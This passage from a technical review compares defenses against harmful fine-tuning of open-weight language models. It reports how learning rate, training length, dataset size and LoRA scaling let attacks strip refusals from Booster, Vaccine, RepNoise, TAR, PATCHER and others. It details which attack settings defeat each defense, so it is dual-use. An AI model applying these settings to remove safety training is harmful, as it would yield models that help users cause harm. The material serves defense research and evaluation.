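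Lisa does not follow the rule. The same interpolation gives a harmful score of about 62%, but the measured score was 55.4% after one epoch and no higher after five. The model learned the math task and the harmful answers at the same time, between five and ten epochs, when its accuracy and harmful score both jumped by about 17 points. Lisa's switching between datasets may explain why the user's data takes longer to have an effect.

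### The same learning rate can mean very different attacks

The Antidote experiments start from a poorly aligned model. At a learning rate of 1e-7, where the weights barely move, the undefended model already gives harmful answers to 52.8% of the prompts. That share can rise by only about 27 points over the whole sweep, compared with more than 70 in the Booster tests. A defense can't preserve refusals that the model never learned during alignment, so the Antidote results may understate how well Vaccine and RepNoise work.

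The learning rate alone is also a poor guide to an attack's strength. After 20 epochs of GSM8K at 1e-5, the undefended Llama2-7B scores 80.1% in the Antidote preprint. For the same task, rate and number of epochs, Huang and colleagues report 14.8% in one table of the Booster paper and the 23.2% given earlier in another. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer defense with nearly the same recipe as Booster's. Its undefended model scored 15.6% with a harmful share of 0.1 and 23.9% with a share of 0.2. Antidote also used a harmful share of 0.2, yet its undefended model scored 56 points higher.

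The remaining differences are the number of examples (5,000 in the Antidote tests and 1,000 in the Antibody tests), the adapters, and the alignment stage. The model in the Antibody tests scored only 2.1% after fine-tuning on clean data, so a large part of the gap probably existed before the attack. An attack at a learning rate of 1e-5 can therefore be anything from mild to saturated, and the rate used in one paper can't be used to determine the rate another setup needs.

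### How far one training step goes

Booster's alignment stage simulates a single attack step of length 0.1, which invites a comparison with the length of a real step. The length of a step is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the trained weights. An Adam step moves each trained weight by about the learning rate η, so with N trained weights

step length ≈ η × √N

The following order-of-magnitude estimate is not a published result. Booster's adapters have rank 32. The estimate assumes, by analogy with the Vaccine experiments, that they cover the four attention matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. Each matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, so its adapter has 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 weights. The 128 adapters together have N ≈ 33.6 million weights, so √N is about 5,800. If the adapters covered only two of the four matrices, √N would be about 4,100, and if they also covered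 the other large matrices in each layer, it would be about 8,900. The choice of matrices therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 either way. On the same assumption, the rank-256 adapters in the Antidote tests would have eight times as many weights.

| Learning rate | Step length, rank 32 (Booster) | Step length, rank 256 (Antidote) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 1e-4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
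| 1e-3 | 6 | 16 |

At Booster's default learning rate, each real step is about half as long as the step it simulates. At 1e-4, each real step would be about six times as long as the simulated one. These ratios are not enough to conclude that Booster protects the model out to a distance of 0.1 and fails against anything that goes further.

The default attack, which takes 2,000 steps, already contradicts this. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the weights would end up about √2,000 × 0.06, or 2.6, from where they started, which is 26 times the simulated distance. Steps in similar directions would move them much further. Yet Booster kept its harmful score far below the undefended model's.

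In the Booster paper, a simulated step length of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 4.7%, slightly better than the default, while a length of 1 gave 78.0%. These results also suggest that the length of the simulated step does not set the limit of protection. If it did, the shorter step should have done worse and the longer one better.

A likely explanation is that the simulated step is really a way to measure slope. Over a short distance, the drop in harmful loss that Booster penalizes is approximately

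h(w) − h(w′) ≈ α × ‖∇h(w)‖

where α is here the length of the simulated step and ‖∇h(w)‖ is the size of the harmful gradient. Booster therefore trains the model to have a small harmful gradient, or in other words to sit on a flat part of the harmful loss. Nothing limits the flat part to a radius of 0.1. If the step is too long, the approximation breaks down and the penalty no longer measures the local slope, which fits the failure at a length of 1.

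Adam cancels the overall size of the gradient, so a small harmful gradient would not by itself slow an attack on purely harmful data. In a mixed batch, though, the harmless examples would supply most of the gradient and mostly determine how the weights change, which would slow the harmful learning without stopping it. Nguyen and colleagues, whose defense also flattens the harmful loss, warn that small harmful gradients can add up over many updates.

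On this account, a higher learning rate moves the model off the flat part in fewer steps. The estimate doesn't show how far the flat part extends, so experimenters have to run attacks to find the threshold learning rate for Booster.

### Booster and Antibody at higher rates

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test for Booster and their own defense, Antibody, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Antibody has two parts. Its alignment stage resembles Booster's, except that the strength of the flatness penalty adapts at every step. It also includes a fine-tuning stage that gives each example in a batch its own weight. For a prompt x with the user's answer y, it computes

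r = log( P(y | x) / P(refusal | x) )

where P is the probability that the current model assigns to an answer. An aligned model finds a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get a low r and count for little in the update. Since the provider has to apply these weights during training, the complete defense works only on a hosted service.

The default attack uses 1,000 GSM8K examples with a harmful share of 0.2, a learning rate of 1e-5, a batch size of 16 and 20 epochs, or 1,250 steps. Averaged over three runs, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 23.9%, compared with 9.1% for Booster and 1.2% for Antibody. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate, Booster's score climbed rapidly, while Antibody's stayed low until 1e-4 and then rose significantly. When they increased the number of epochs from 10 to 100, Booster became much more harmful, while Antibody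 stayed below 10%.

Booster's low harmful score in the default test does not hold at higher learning rates, and Antibody also fails at a rate only ten times the default. The weighting probably makes this failure worse. The weights come from the model under attack, and Nguyen and colleagues note that as the model drifts toward harmful behavior, it gives harmful examples more weight. They added a training objective at the alignment stage to counter this. The sweep compares the two defenses only on harmful score and omits the undefended model, so it does not show how much of Booster's gain survives at each rate or whether Antibody still learns the math task just as well.

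Taking accuracy into account changes the comparison in another of their tests, which ran for 100 epochs on the AlpacaEval instructions. Lisa, the older defense, was much safer than Antibody at nearly the same fine-tune accuracy. Lisa scored 11.4% (lower is safer) with an accuracy of 57.6%, and Antibody scored 24.2% with 58.1%.

### Rates that are too low or too high

An experimenter can't raise the learning rate without limit, because very large steps destroy the model's ability to write. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) looked for both ends of the usable range in *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise. They attacked Llama2-7B-chat with purely harmful data, usually for one epoch, and scored its answers by averaging a classifier's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The chat model scored 0.05 before the attack.

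| Learning rate | Chat model | Chat model with RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2e-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 4e-5 | 0.72 | 0.00 (disfluent) |
| 5e-5 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 7e-5 | 0.77 | 0.00 (disfluent) |
| 9e-5 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 1e-4 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5e-4 | 0.00 (disfluent) | 0.00 (disfluent) |

At 1e-5, the attack has no effect on the undefended model, so any defense would look perfect. The undefended model also gets a perfect score at 5e-4, but only because it no longer writes fluent text. Evaluations should therefore check fluency as well as accuracy when a harmful score is near zero. Two of RepNoise's zero scores come from disfluent models, at rates where the undefended model still writes normally. An attacker would get nothing useful from those models either, but because they are damaged rather than because they refuse.

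Rosati and colleagues used learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5 for their main results. They explain that lower rates did not produce harmful models and that rates around 5e-4 often produced disfluent ones, and they describe their choice of three values within that range as arbitrary. With 1,000 harmful examples at 3e-5, Vaccine scored 0.28 and the undefended model 0.47. Doubling the rate to 6e-5 removed nearly all of Vaccine's gain, with scores of 0.70 and 0.73. Using 10,000 examples at 3e-5 had a similar effect, with scores of 0.73 and 0.74. These results come from a different group, which started from a well-aligned model, and they show the same weakness in Vaccine as the Antidote tests.

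RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six of these attacks. However, none of the three chosen rates fell between 8e-5 and the point where the model breaks, and an attack in that range works. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report that 10,000 examples at 3e-4 raised RepNoise to 0.74, as high as the undefended model. They left this out of the main results because they wanted to show settings where other methods had succeeded. That is a reasonable way to compare defenses, but it makes RepNoise look more durable than it is.

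Training for longer also defeated RepNoise. Two epochs were enough with 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 8e-5 or above. This helps explain why RepNoise did so well in its own paper but had almost no effect in the Antidote tests, where the attack ran for 20 epochs. In the Antidote preprint, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Rosati's group had already described and explained the sensitivity to learning rate.

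Rosati and colleagues define resistance, following an earlier paper of theirs on conditions for immunizing a model, as the number of training steps an attacker needs to push harmfulness above a chosen threshold. That number means little without the learning rate. With a batch size of 8, one epoch on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps. At a learning rate of 8e-5, RepNoise withstood 1,250 steps but not 2,500, and at 3e-4 it did not withstand 1,250.

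Even at a fixed learning rate, the result varies with the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The main results all use seed 42. With seed 17, RepNoise withstood three epochs at 8e-5, and it withstood one epoch at every rate up to the point where the model broke. With seed 7, it failed after one epoch at 8e-5, although it held at that setting in the main results.

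## Training length: steps, epochs and examples

An attacker can make an attack stronger without changing the learning rate by training for more steps, making more passes over the same examples, or using more distinct examples.

An attacker needs only computing time to train for more steps or epochs, but has to obtain any new harmful examples. Public collections such as BeaverTails make this easy for general harmful questions, while examples on a specialized subject may be scarce.

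The experiments described so far don't separate steps, epochs and examples well. Huang and colleagues raised steps and distinct examples together in Booster's series. In the Antidote preprint, they tested extra epochs only at a learning rate so high that Vaccine failed after the first epoch.

### More harmful examples at a fixed number of steps

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how Vaccine and RepNoise hold up as training continues. Tiansheng Huang also led the work on Vaccine and Booster. The team fine-tuned three aligned versions of Llama2-7B on data that was 10% harmful and measured the models after different numbers of steps. The loss on harmful answers fell and the harmful score rose in all three, though more slowly with the two defenses. The team concluded that alignment-stage training can't suppress harmful learning well enough, so their own method, Panacea, repairs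 the model after fine-tuning by adding a calculated change to its weights, which only a provider that controls the fine-tuned model can do.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the number of harmful examples. The attack uses 1,000 examples, with school mathematics as the harmless task, and runs for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5. Wang and colleagues varied the harmful share, so the number of steps stayed fixed and the model saw each example 20 times:

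| Distinct harmful examples | None | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | Vaccine's lead over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 27.5% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 21.0% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 45.8% | 32.0% | 25.4% | 42.3% | 20.4 |
| 150 | 56.2% | 42.9% | 40.3% | 60.7% | 15.9 |
| 200 | 67.0% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 69.3% | 11.8 |
| 250 | 69.4% | 62.4% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 3.5 |

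From 100 examples on, Vaccine's score is close to the undefended model's score in the row above: 25.4% against 27.5%, 40.3% against 45.8%, 55.2% against 56.2%, and 65.9% against 67.0%. In this setup, an attacker therefore needs about 50 more harmful examples to reach a similar score against Vaccine. As with Booster's delay on film reviews, the gap between the defended and undefended models peaks and then nearly disappears as the undefended model's score levels off.

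In Wang and colleagues' test, Booster leads by only 3.5 points at 100 examples and does worse than no defense from 150 on. In the Booster paper, it led by 13.7 points on the same task with 100 harmful examples. The main difference between the two attacks is that Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate.

### Six defenses over three epochs

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested training length on more defenses and more models. The team applied six defenses to each of four chat models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). They then attacked every model, defended or not, with the same recipe.

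Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails and no harmless data. Three epochs at a batch size of 8 took 3,375 steps and gave 27,000 harmful exposures, compared with 2,000 in Booster's default attack. They used LoRA adapters of rank 16 with α = 32, which doubles the learned change, while the settings in the Booster tests divide it by eight. They repeated each attack at peak learning rates of 1e-5, 3e-5 and 1e-4. Testing six defenses on four models at these three rates took 72 runs, and attacking the undefended models took 12 more.

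Two of the defenses are Vaccine and Booster. The other four work as follows:

- VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) uses a trial harmful fine-tuning to find the alignment examples that a model tends to forget. It then trains the model under small weight changes and gives more weight to whichever group of examples the model currently handles worse.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers in a way that small weight changes do not reverse. Its developers designed it to remove knowledge about biological weapons, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to refusals.
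- CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary dialogue. The aim is to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.
- SDD has a similar aim. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who removes this habit also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the attack data, and the judge model StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. They also measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average StrongREJECT score can't be compared directly with the harmfulness scores in other experiments, because it is not a percentage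 of harmful answers.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. No defense gave complete protection in these runs, but a defense that prevented nine tenths of the damage would still count as a failure by this measure. The comparison with the undefended model shows how much protection remains.

On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. A gap of at most 0.013 is too small to mean much. The defenses work in quite different ways, so their similar results are good evidence that this attack removes whatever protection they added to this model.

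Results for the other models are more mixed. At the same rate, the harmfulness of Vaccine on Llama-2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its capability on the test questions also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537. The harmfulness of CTRAP on Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a much smaller drop than the collapse CTRAP aims for.

VAA did better on two models, but both lost capability. On Zephyr, its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, its capability was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 at the highest rate. A developer would give up much of the model's usefulness for this protection. On Qwen3 at the highest rate, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. That final capability score is about what random guessing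 would get, since most of the questions have four options. Harmfulness therefore probably dropped because the model was broken, not because it had become safer.

### Which kind of longer training the experiment tests

During the first epoch of this attack, which ends at step 1,125, the model trains on eight new examples at each step, so the effects of more steps and more distinct examples can't be separated. Only the last three checkpoints, at steps 1,557, 2,292 and 3,375, come after the first epoch. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. The experiment therefore gives much more evidence about taking more steps on new examples than about repeating examples.

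The learning-rate schedule also makes the curves harder to interpret. The rate climbs for 337 steps and then declines to zero along a cosine curve. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints fall within the climb, when the model has barely trained. Zloczower and colleagues warn that these early checkpoints do not show how little training an attacker would need with a schedule designed for a short run. A defended model may still look safe at step 331 only because the attack up to that point was weak.

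The third epoch adds little training because the learning rate is close to zero by then. Adding up the learning rate over the steps in each epoch gives a rough measure of that epoch's share of the training, which is about 54% for the first, 39% for the second and 7% for the third. A harmfulness curve that flattens in the third epoch may do so because of the low learning rate, so these runs can't establish that an attack is saturated. Separate attacks of different lengths, each with its own complete schedule, would test for saturation better.

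Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, one dataset and one training objective. They used the same 600 questions to measure capability and to choose settings for four of the defenses, so those capability figures are not an independent check. They acknowledge that three epochs is a limited budget and that VAA on Zephyr might fail under a longer attack.

### The argument that limited defenses wear off

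Zloczower and colleagues also explain why longer training should defeat these defenses. They reviewed fifteen defenses and sorted them into four loss templates, which are general forms of the quantity that the defender minimizes. All four contain an ordinary alignment loss, a(w), which is low when a model with weights w refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. In the table, c(w) is the loss on harmless tasks, h(w) is the loss on harmful answers, and the constants α, β and λ set the balance between terms.

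| Template | Quantity that the defender minimizes | Assumption about the attack | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | the largest a(w + δ) over all allowed disturbances δ, plus λc(w) | It disturbs the weights or embeddings by a limited amount | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | a(w) − βh(w) + αR(w), where R(w) measures the useful structure left in embeddings of harmful text | It has to build on the embeddings that exist at release | RepNoise |
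| Look-ahead | a(w) + λR(w′), where w′ is the weights after a simulated attack and R is a penalty | It resembles a short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | a(w) plus a term that ties progress on harmful answers to damage on harmless tasks | It cannot break the link between the two | SDD |

A developer who releases a model's weights can act only once, before the attack. Any defense added then relies on a limited model of the attacker, as in the third column. After release, nothing enforces the protection, because the attacker minimizes a loss that contains none of the defender's terms. The attacker also decides how many updates to make. With enough updates, the weights will leave the region the defense was built for, or the attack will run longer than the defense was designed to withstand, and the protection will stop working.

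The parts about timing and control are hard to dispute for released weights. The claim that every defense relies on a limited model of the attacker is also plausible, although the four categories are somewhat loose. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote (unrelated to Huang's Antidote) as a robust basin in their tables but describe it under look-ahead in the text.

The last part of this argument is the weakest. A defense can protect a model beyond the conditions it was trained for. Booster, for example, simulates a single attack step but still gives substantial protection after its default attack, which is far longer. More steps also don't necessarily keep moving the weights further away. Training slows down wherever the gradient is small or inconsistent, so an attack could in principle settle at weights where the model still refuses. Even if the weights leave the protected region,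 the attacker may end up with a useless model, as happened with VAA on Qwen3.

In its most general form, the conclusion is true but not very informative. An attacker with unlimited resources could train a harmful model from scratch, so no defense can withstand every budget. Developers need to know how much a defense adds to the resources an attack requires, but the argument implies only that resistance will fall as training continues, not whether this takes 500 steps or 500,000.

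The 72 runs fit that prediction but don't prove the explanation. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses, none of them from the information-removal category. They also didn't measure whether protection failed when the weights left the region that each defense assumes. Experimenters could test the mechanism by building versions of one defense for different disturbance sizes or simulated attack lengths and checking whether the point of failure moves accordingly.

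### How TAR's claim changed from thousands of steps to hundreds

TAR is a useful test of the argument because its developers made an explicit claim about attack length. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote in the preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning." In the version published at the ICLR conference (2025), they changed "thousands" to "hundreds."

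The tests also changed. Most of them evaluate a safeguard that removes specialized knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Random guessing would score 25%, and lower accuracy after the attack means better protection.

| | Preprint | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack length in the threat model | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
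| Default test attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of different attacks | up to 28 | up to 26 |
| Average biosecurity accuracy after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average chemical security accuracy after attacks | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Average cybersecurity accuracy after attacks | 29.5% | 28.6% |

The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, so TAR's averages look strong in both versions, but an attacker needs only one attack to work. In the ICLR results, six of the 26 attacks brought biosecurity accuracy above 50%, and the most effective one brought it to 68%. In that version, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's protection varies under LoRA-style attacks and at some learning rates not used in its training. They also thank members of a group led by Xiangyu Qi, who showed that changing the attack settings could overturn TAR's results. That exchange probably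 contributed to the more modest claim.

The step claim is also weak evidence of how well TAR protects refusals. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average after five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% without TAR. With TAR, the model's score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

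The preprint contains evidence that a defense can withstand attacks longer than those it was trained on. TAR trains against simulated attacks of 64 steps. In one test at a learning rate of 2e-5, Tamirisa and colleagues continued the attack for 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never dropped below 7. With LLMU, an older method for removing knowledge, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the range where knowledge usually returns. Simulating longer attacks during training made TAR's plateau longer and higher. This evidence comes from only one attack at one learning rate.

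### Training against longer simulated attacks

If protection fades because the simulated attacks are too short, the defender can simulate longer ones. Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defender can't win this way, because the attacker chooses a budget after seeing the finished model. They are right if extra training takes the attacker little compute. Longer simulations could still work if a moderate increase in their length made real attacks require much more compute.

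Trying this with TAR takes a lot of compute because it needs new simulated attacks for every update of the defense. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which needs less compute because it reuses each simulated attack many times.

PATCHER alternates between attack and defense. In the attack stage, it copies the current model and trains the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps with full-parameter fine-tuning. The attack vector δ is the total change in the copy's weights. In the defense stage, PATCHER trains the original model on safe answers for 1,000 steps while keeping δ fixed, and minimizes

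½ s(w + δ) + ½ s(w)

where s is the loss on safe answers. The first term trains the model to keep refusing after someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse as released. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times. This comes to 15,000 defense steps but only 4,500 attack steps, whereas a new 300-step attack for each defense step would take 4.5 million. The whole process takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary alignment, which is less than Booster or TAR needed in the same tests.

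The developers support the idea with a mathematical bound. A defender would ideally follow the gradient of the safe-answer loss after the real attack, but has to use a substitute based on the simulated one. If the simulated attack has T₁ steps, the real attack has T₂ steps and T₁ ≤ T₂, the relative error σ in that gradient satisfies

σ ≤ η [ M₁T₂ + M₂G (T₂ − T₁) ] + smaller terms

Here η is the learning rate, M₁ and M₂ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Increasing T₁ shrinks the second term, which is the argument for longer simulations. But the first term depends only on the real attack, so the bound grows with every attack step and with the learning rate, even if the defender guesses the attack's length exactly. The actual error may not grow this way, but the theoretical guarantee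 weakens as the attacker trains for longer, much as Zloczower and colleagues argue.

### PATCHER's results at the default budget

PATCHER's developers mostly tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The default attack updates all the weights, using 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5. They report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts for which a judge model, Qwen3-Max, gives the answer the worst of five grades. The figures are averages over five seeds on three sets of prompts:

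| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

PATCHER cuts the attack success rate by more than half on each set. Vaccine and Booster do slightly or clearly worse than no defense, which is consistent with their failures under strong attacks elsewhere. TAR's results are very poor, possibly because its recipe didn't suit this small model, so the comparison with TAR doesn't mean much.

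PATCHER's simulated attack runs for 300 steps and the real attack for 2,000, but the two are closer in length when measured by harmful examples. Both use four examples per step. All of the simulated attack's examples are harmful, which gives 1,200 harmful exposures, compared with 1,600 of 8,000 in the real attack. By that measure, the real attack is only a third longer.

PATCHER also works less well against harmful data from a dataset not used in its training. When the attack used examples from one such dataset, Toxic-DPO, its success rate on AdvBench was 71.4%, only 4.7 points lower than without a defense. On Llama3-8B, a larger model, the default attack succeeded 46.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.8% without a defense.

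### Longer attacks and larger datasets

Two further tests separate the effect of repeating attack data from the effect of varying it. One, in the PATCHER paper, kept the attack data the same and changed the number of steps. Across the different lengths, PATCHER reduced the attack success rate by an average of 51% on AdvBench, 41% on BeaverTails and 44% on HEx-PHI, relative to the undefended model. The gap stayed about the same as the number of steps rose. This is the best evidence here that protection doesn't always wear off with more steps, at least within the range tested and on a small fixed dataset.

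In the other test, PATCHER's developers varied the number of examples. Its protection was strongest with small datasets and weakened gradually as they grew. The developers suggest that a larger dataset moves the weights along more varied paths, some of which do not resemble the stored attack vectors. So an attacker seems to gain more against PATCHER from new examples than from further passes over old ones. It would be useful to test PATCHER against the 9,000-example attack by Zloczower and colleagues, who did not include it in their tests.

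Lengthening the simulated attack also helps less after a point. With simulated attacks of only 50 steps, PATCHER gave no robust protection. Results improved quickly up to 300 steps and then much more slowly. The developers think that simulated and real attacks diverge because they use different data, which simulating more steps can't fix. Computing a new attack vector every 200 defense steps instead of every 1,000 did help, cutting the attack success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%.

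### PATCHER under other attack settings

The developers also varied the attack's settings while keeping the defense the same. The next table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three prompt sets. The default row is an average of the results above.

| Change to the default attack | None | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER | PATCHER's lead over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% | 30.2 |
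| Learning rate 2e-5 | 57.3% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 44.7% | 12.6 |
| Learning rate 5e-5 | 79.9% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| Learning rate 1e-4 | 70.2% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 59.1% | 11.1 |
| Batch size 8 | 37.4% | 63.1% | 45.6% | 31.3% | 6.1 |
| Batch size 16 | 31.9% | 59.9% | 52.2% | 19.7% | 12.2 |
| Cosine schedule | 39.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 28.0% | 11.8 |
| Warm-up, then constant rate | 38.9% | 61.4% | 55.6% | 23.9% | 15.0 |
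| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 10.8 |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1% | 27.7% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) instead of math | 48.8% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 42.8% | 6.0 |
| Coding tasks instead of math | 48.7% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 36.2% | 12.5 |
| All harmful examples last | 44.5% | 75.5% | 63.5% | 30.8% | 13.7 |
| All harmful examples first | 30.2% | 72.6% | 40.9% | 21.9% | 8.3 |
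| LoRA, rank 32, 1e-5 | 1.3% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32, 5e-5 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 6.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128, 1e-5 | 8.9% | 51.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% | −1.4 |
| LoRA, rank 128, 5e-5 | 73.9% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 63.3% | 10.6 |

PATCHER still does better than the undefended model in nearly every row, but its lead is never much more than half its lead at the default. Doubling only the learning rate raises the attack success rate against PATCHER from 20.9% to 44.7%. The developers concede that a moderate learning rate of 5e-5 is a real threat, and suggest simulating attacks with a wider range of learning rates and optimizers.

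Four other attacks start with a different training loss before ordinary fine-tuning. Against these, PATCHER ranged from 6.6 points ahead to 6.8 points behind, so the defense depends heavily on the attacker using the loss it simulates.

Comparisons between rows need some caution. A warm-up should hardly affect a 2,000-step attack, yet the undefended model scores 12 points lower in the warm-up row than at the default. Something else may differ between the main experiment and these tests, which may account for part of PATCHER's exceptionally large lead at the default. The batch-size rows are also ambiguous, because the developers don't state whether they fixed the number of steps or the number of epochs. With a batch size of 16, keeping 2,000 steps gives 6,400 harmful exposures, which is a longer attack than the default, while keeping eight epochs gives only 500 steps, which is a shorter one.

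The choice of judge matters even more. When the developers had four other language models grade answers from the default attack, the average success rate against the undefended model fell from 51.1% to between 13.5% and 21.6%. The rate against PATCHER fell less, from 20.9% to between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER still came first under every judge, but its lead over no defense shrank from 30 points to between 3 and 6, which is close to the variation between seeds. A student also labelled 650 answers by hand and found that 74% to 81% of those Qwen3-Max had flagged were harmful, depending on the prompt set. The developers don't report which models wrote those answers, so this check doesn't show whether Qwen3-Max's mistakes favor PATCHER.

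## LoRA adapters and full-parameter fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues attacked Vaccine, Lisa and Booster only with LoRA. They chose it partly because it needs few resources, and Booster's default attack took them about six minutes and 40 GB of GPU memory. Someone who has the weights can also run full-parameter fine-tuning, or LoRA with a different adapter. So a LoRA-only test doesn't show whether a full-parameter attack would do more damage, or whether the adapter it used made for a strong LoRA attack.

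### How α/r changes the learning rate

LoRA adds (α/r)BA to a frozen weight matrix W, where α is a scaling constant (not the length of Booster's simulated step, which is also written α). The Booster tests use r = 32 and α = 4, which multiplies BA by 1/8. A common alternative is α = 2r, which multiplies BA by 2. Tamirisa and colleagues used that ratio in their LoRA attacks on TAR (r = 16, α = 32), and Zloczower and colleagues used the same ratio in their three-epoch attacks. If an entry of BA is 0.008 after training, Booster's adapter changes the matching weight by 0.001, while an adapter with α = 2r changes it by 0.016.

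The effect on the learning rate depends on the optimizer. Let s = α/r, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix. In a new adapter B starts at zero, so only B changes in the first step. Under the basic update rule,

ΔB = −η s G Aᵀ

ΔW = s ΔB A = −η s² G AᵀA

Under plain gradient descent, the first change to W is proportional to s², so raising s = α/r from 1/8 to 2 makes that change 256 times as large. With AdamW, the optimizer in Booster's attack, each entry of B moves by about η whatever the value of s, so the change to W is proportional only to s. At rank 32, a learning rate of 1e-5 with α = 2r therefore produces about the same first change to W as a rate of 1.6e-4 with Booster's α = 4.

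Comparing adapters of different ranks is less exact. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products. If the products have random signs, the sum grows with √r and the change to W is proportional to α/√r. If they all have the same sign, the change is proportional to α. The adapter in the TAR tests therefore moves the weights 11 times as far per step as Booster's in the first case and 8 times as far in the second, rather than 16 times.

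A rough estimate, which is not a published result, extends the comparison to full-parameter training. Common LoRA software fills A with random numbers of typical size 1/√(3k), where k is the number of columns in W. For the attention matrices of Llama2-7B, k is 4,096 and the typical size is about 0.009. With random signs, the first Adam step changes a typical entry of W by

η × s × √r × 0.009

This comes to about 0.006η with Booster's settings and 0.1η with the more common α = 2r at rank 32. A full-parameter step changes the same entry by about η. At the same reported learning rate, the first full-parameter step therefore moves each weight about 160 times as far as Booster's adapter does and about 10 times as far as the more common one. The difference in effect is probably smaller, because LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions, which can alter the model's output more than the size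 of the change suggests. Changes to A also start to matter once B has moved away from zero.

### How much each method learns

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a general study of LoRA by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training. With each method at its best rate, LoRA learned as well as full-parameter training on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when the adapters covered only the attention matrices, where Huang and colleagues put them in the Vaccine experiments.

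LoRA can underperform full-parameter fine-tuning on larger training jobs. Dan Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on programming and mathematics in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) and found that LoRA usually learned less of the new subject but kept more of the model's other abilities.

The limit on what LoRA can learn probably matters little for an attack on refusals. Booster's default attack uses only 100 harmful examples, and its adapters have tens of millions of trainable weights by the earlier estimate. The limit could matter more when the attacker wants to restore specialized knowledge. The standard attacks in the TAR preprint run for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64, so they process 64,000 passages of text. Full-parameter training may have an advantage in these attacks.

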